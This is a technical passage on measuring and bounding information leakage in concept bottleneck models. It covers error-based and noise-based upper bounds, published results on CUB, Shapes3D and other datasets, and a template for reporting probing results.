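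Planting the signal in the images tests the encoder as well as the probes. The generator in *Measuring What Matters* suits this. It draws 7,680 different robots from nine body parts, each in one of 71 colour schemes, and the resolution controls how visible each part is. At some resolutions a machine can detect the type of mouth but a person can't, and at others neither can detect the knees. A tester could leave the mouth off the concept list and lower the resolution step by step. A classifier trained on the images would show when the mouth can no longer be detected in them, and probing the activations would show how much earlier it becomes undetectable there.

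### Counting the errors of a rounded layer

An upper bound on leakage has to cover signals that nobody thought to plant as a test. If a layer passes on only yes/no values, the bound can be calculated from how often its units are wrong.

Let C be the true concepts, B the rounded values, X the input and E the pattern of errors, meaning the list of units that are wrong. For someone who knows the true concepts, learning B is the same as learning E. Therefore

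I(B; X | C) ≤ H(B | C) = H(E | C) ≤ h(e₁) + h(e₂) + … + h(e_k)

where eⱼ is the error rate of unit j and h(e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. A unit that is wrong 3% of the time contributes 0.19 bits, so 112 such units can hold at most about 22 bits beyond the concepts.

In the CUB models of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, about 4.4% of the concept predictions are wrong, which gives a bound of 29 bits on the leaked information. Identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits, so leakage within the bound could still identify the species. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.8% per unit before the bound ruled this out. Rounding therefore guarantees little by itself, whichever side is right in the dispute over whether hard models leak.

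The sum is too high if errors occur together. If four units for parts of the foot always fail on the same photographs, they contribute 0.19 bits in total, not 0.78. A tester can account for this by training a model to predict the whole error pattern from the true concepts. The model's cross-entropy on new photographs can't be lower than H(E | C), apart from sampling error, so it is also an upper bound on the leakage. A weak model only loosens this bound, so it can't hide leakage the way a weak probe can.

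Even a perfect model of the errors bounds only the total extra information, which includes which photographs are blurred. The bound does not measure how much of that total concerns the background.

The bound also requires that the task head receive only the rounded values, and it doesn't limit what someone could learn by reading the scores before rounding.

Rounding the concept scores lowers accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, jointly trained models identified the species in 70.8% of CUB images with soft scores and 65.0% with hard ones, although both got 95.6% of the concepts right.

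### Adding noise and penalising deviations

Noise can limit a soft layer in much the same way, since it blurs the fine differences between scores that would otherwise carry unlimited detail. Almudévar and colleagues combine noise with a training penalty. Each unit outputs

Zⱼ = fⱼ(X) + noise

where the noise is normally distributed with variance σ². The concept has a fixed value g(Cⱼ), which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty is the squared distance between fⱼ(X) and that fixed value.

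To see why this limits leakage, let p(z | x) be the distribution of the unit's output for one photograph, and p(z | c) its distribution over all photographs with the same concept value. Let q(z | c) be a normal distribution with variance σ² centred on the fixed value. Writing D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = E[D(p(z | x) ‖ q(z | c))] − E[D(p(z | c) ‖ q(z | c))]

The second term is an average of divergences, so it is never negative, and leaving it out gives an upper bound. The divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². This gives

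I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) ≤ E[(fⱼ(X) − g(Cⱼ))²] / 2σ² nats

With unit noise and a mean squared deviation of 0.1, the bound is 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits. The unit still conveys its own concept well, because noise of this size makes an output of 3 negative only about 1 time in 740.

The bounds for separate units add up, so a limit of only 0.07 bits per unit allows a total of 8 bits across 112 units, slightly more than it takes to identify the species. Suppose every unit's output shifts up by 0.32 when there is water behind the bird and down by 0.32 when there is land, giving each unit a mean squared deviation of 0.1. If the two backgrounds are equally common, a probe on one unit could guess the background correctly 62% of the time, and a probe that averaged all 112 would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

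The bound holds only if the noise stays on when the model is used, even though switching it off after training would make predictions more stable. If a unit outputs 3.001 for water and 2.999 for land, its deviation can leak less than a millionth of a bit with the noise on, but the output reveals the background every time with the noise off. The guarantee would also fail if a noise-free copy reached the task head by another route, such as the energy-based model's route around the concepts.

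The guarantee also covers only one noisy copy of the scores per photograph. Someone who can run the same photograph 1,000 times with fresh noise can average out most of the noise, and the bound rises in proportion to the number of runs.

Calculating the bound from a training log is risky because the published algorithm measures the deviation after adding noise, which raises the average deviation by the noise variance. If that variance is 1, a logged value of 1.1 corresponds to a true deviation of 0.1. It is safer to compute the deviation from the noise-free outputs, on photographs the encoder has not trained on.

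Wrong concept predictions limit how low the bound can go. If zero separates "yes" from "no", an output on the wrong side is at least 3 away from its fixed value, so each mistake has a squared deviation of at least 9. A unit that is wrong 3% of the time therefore has a mean squared deviation of at least 0.27, which allows 0.19 bits. For 112 such units the bound is 22 bits, no better than rounding. If the units make their mistakes with full confidence, their outputs are 6 away each time, and the bound for the layer rises to 87 bits. A mean squared deviation of 0.1 is possible only for units that are wrong less than about 1.1% of the time.

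### What the penalty costs

Almudévar and colleagues trained models with three penalty strengths. Each cell below lists the uncertainty reduction ratio for the task-relevant nuisances, in percent, and then task accuracy.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| Low penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
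| Medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 0.9 / 90.1 |
| High penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the high penalty removed all the leakage the probes could measure, and accuracy fell to about what hard models achieve on these datasets. The concepts in these datasets contain little information about the object's shape, so a model that relies only on them can't do much better. For nuisances irrelevant to the task, even the low penalty brought the ratio to zero.

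The low-penalty result on Shapes3D shows that a null result from probing can miss a leak. The probes found very little information about the floor and wall colours, yet the model still identified every shape. The concepts provide almost no information about shape, so the model must have been encoding the shape itself. Probing only for the colours would have suggested that the layer leaked almost nothing.

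On CIFAR-10 the penalty hardly reduced the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues say that removing it completely is difficult on such varied data, and they suspect that the encoder's capacity matters. Concept errors probably contributed. About 15% of the concept predictions were wrong, so the penalty could not have guaranteed less than about 63 bits of leakage for the 64 concepts, again assuming a cut-off of zero.

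The strength of the penalty is hard to choose without nuisance labels. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using scores that need only the concepts, such as the oracle impurity score, whose rank correlation with the measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets. Such scores may help to choose between models, but a good rank doesn't show how many bits remain. Parisini and colleagues warn that good performance under intervention doesn't guarantee the absence of leakage either, though they treat poor performance as certain evidence of it.

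*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports gains in accuracy, whereas Almudévar and colleagues report losses. Its method penalises an estimate of all the information the concept scores hold about the input, I(X; Ĉ), including information about the concepts themselves. For a soft, jointly trained model on CUB, one version of the penalty raised species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered the oracle impurity score from 4.7% to 2.0%. With the most predictive half of the concepts removed, the penalty lowered the impurity score only from 16.3% to 13.3%.

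These results are encouraging, but they don't establish an upper bound. For that same type of model, the estimated information about the input rose when the penalty was added, so the penalty doesn't guarantee a limit on that information. The paper attributes the increase to ordinary CBMs compressing too much and losing useful features. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 0.9 made almost no difference to accuracy. The stable accuracy is less surprising because the study's species-level CUB labels already identify the bird.

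Researchers disagree about whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable if it reduces leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that it should not count against a model, since it shows that the predictions depend less on nuisances. Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends some leakage, cites user studies in which people disliked giving up accuracy for interpretability. One extension that Almudévar and colleagues propose might satisfy both sides. It would add a unit to carry the task-relevant nuisances explicitly, while the penalty kept nuisances out of the named units. The upper bound would then apply to the named units but not to the predictions.

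### A reporting template

A reader can judge a probing result only if the report gives enough detail to work out what the test could have missed. The entries in the example column are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Every label tested, including those with no result, and how common each value is | Background: water in 50% of photographs, land in 50% |
| Attachment point | Which numbers the probe received, and whether the task head receives the same ones | All 112 sigmoid scores, exactly as the head receives them |
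| Probe families | Each type of probe and how its settings were chosen | Linear, copy of the task head, two-layer network, boosted trees; settings chosen on tuning data |
| Sample sizes | Photographs and groups in each set, and whether the encoder had trained on them | 2,000 for training, 500 for tuning, 2,000 for testing; all new to the encoder; 200 species in each set |
| Floor and ceiling | Loss from the true concepts alone, and from the concepts with the input | 1.00 bit and 0.20 bits |
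| Controls | Results with shuffled activations, random labels for each species, and an untrained concept layer | No gain after shuffling activations among photographs with identical concepts |
| Detection limit | Form and strength of the planted signal found in 80% of runs | A shift of 0.14 standard deviations in one unit, worth 0.014 bits |

A positive result could read:

> The concept scores contain information about the background that the named concepts do not. On 2,000 new photographs, adding the scores to the true concepts lowered the loss for predicting the background from 1.00 to 0.75 bits (95% interval for the gain: 0.22 to 0.28). This result does not show whether the species predictions depend on the background.

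A null result needs its detection limit in the same paragraph:

> Four types of probe found no information about the background beyond the named concepts (gain 0.00 bits, 95% interval −0.01 to 0.01). The same procedure detected a planted shift of 0.14 standard deviations in one unit (0.014 bits) in 80% of runs. It could have missed weaker signals or signals spread over several units.

An upper bound supports a broader statement, as long as its conditions come with it:

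When unit noise is added once to each photograph's 112 scores, the scores together contain at most 8 bits of information about the photograph beyond the named concepts. This limit applies to any label and any reader who receives one noisy copy of the scores. Scores within this limit could still reveal the species.
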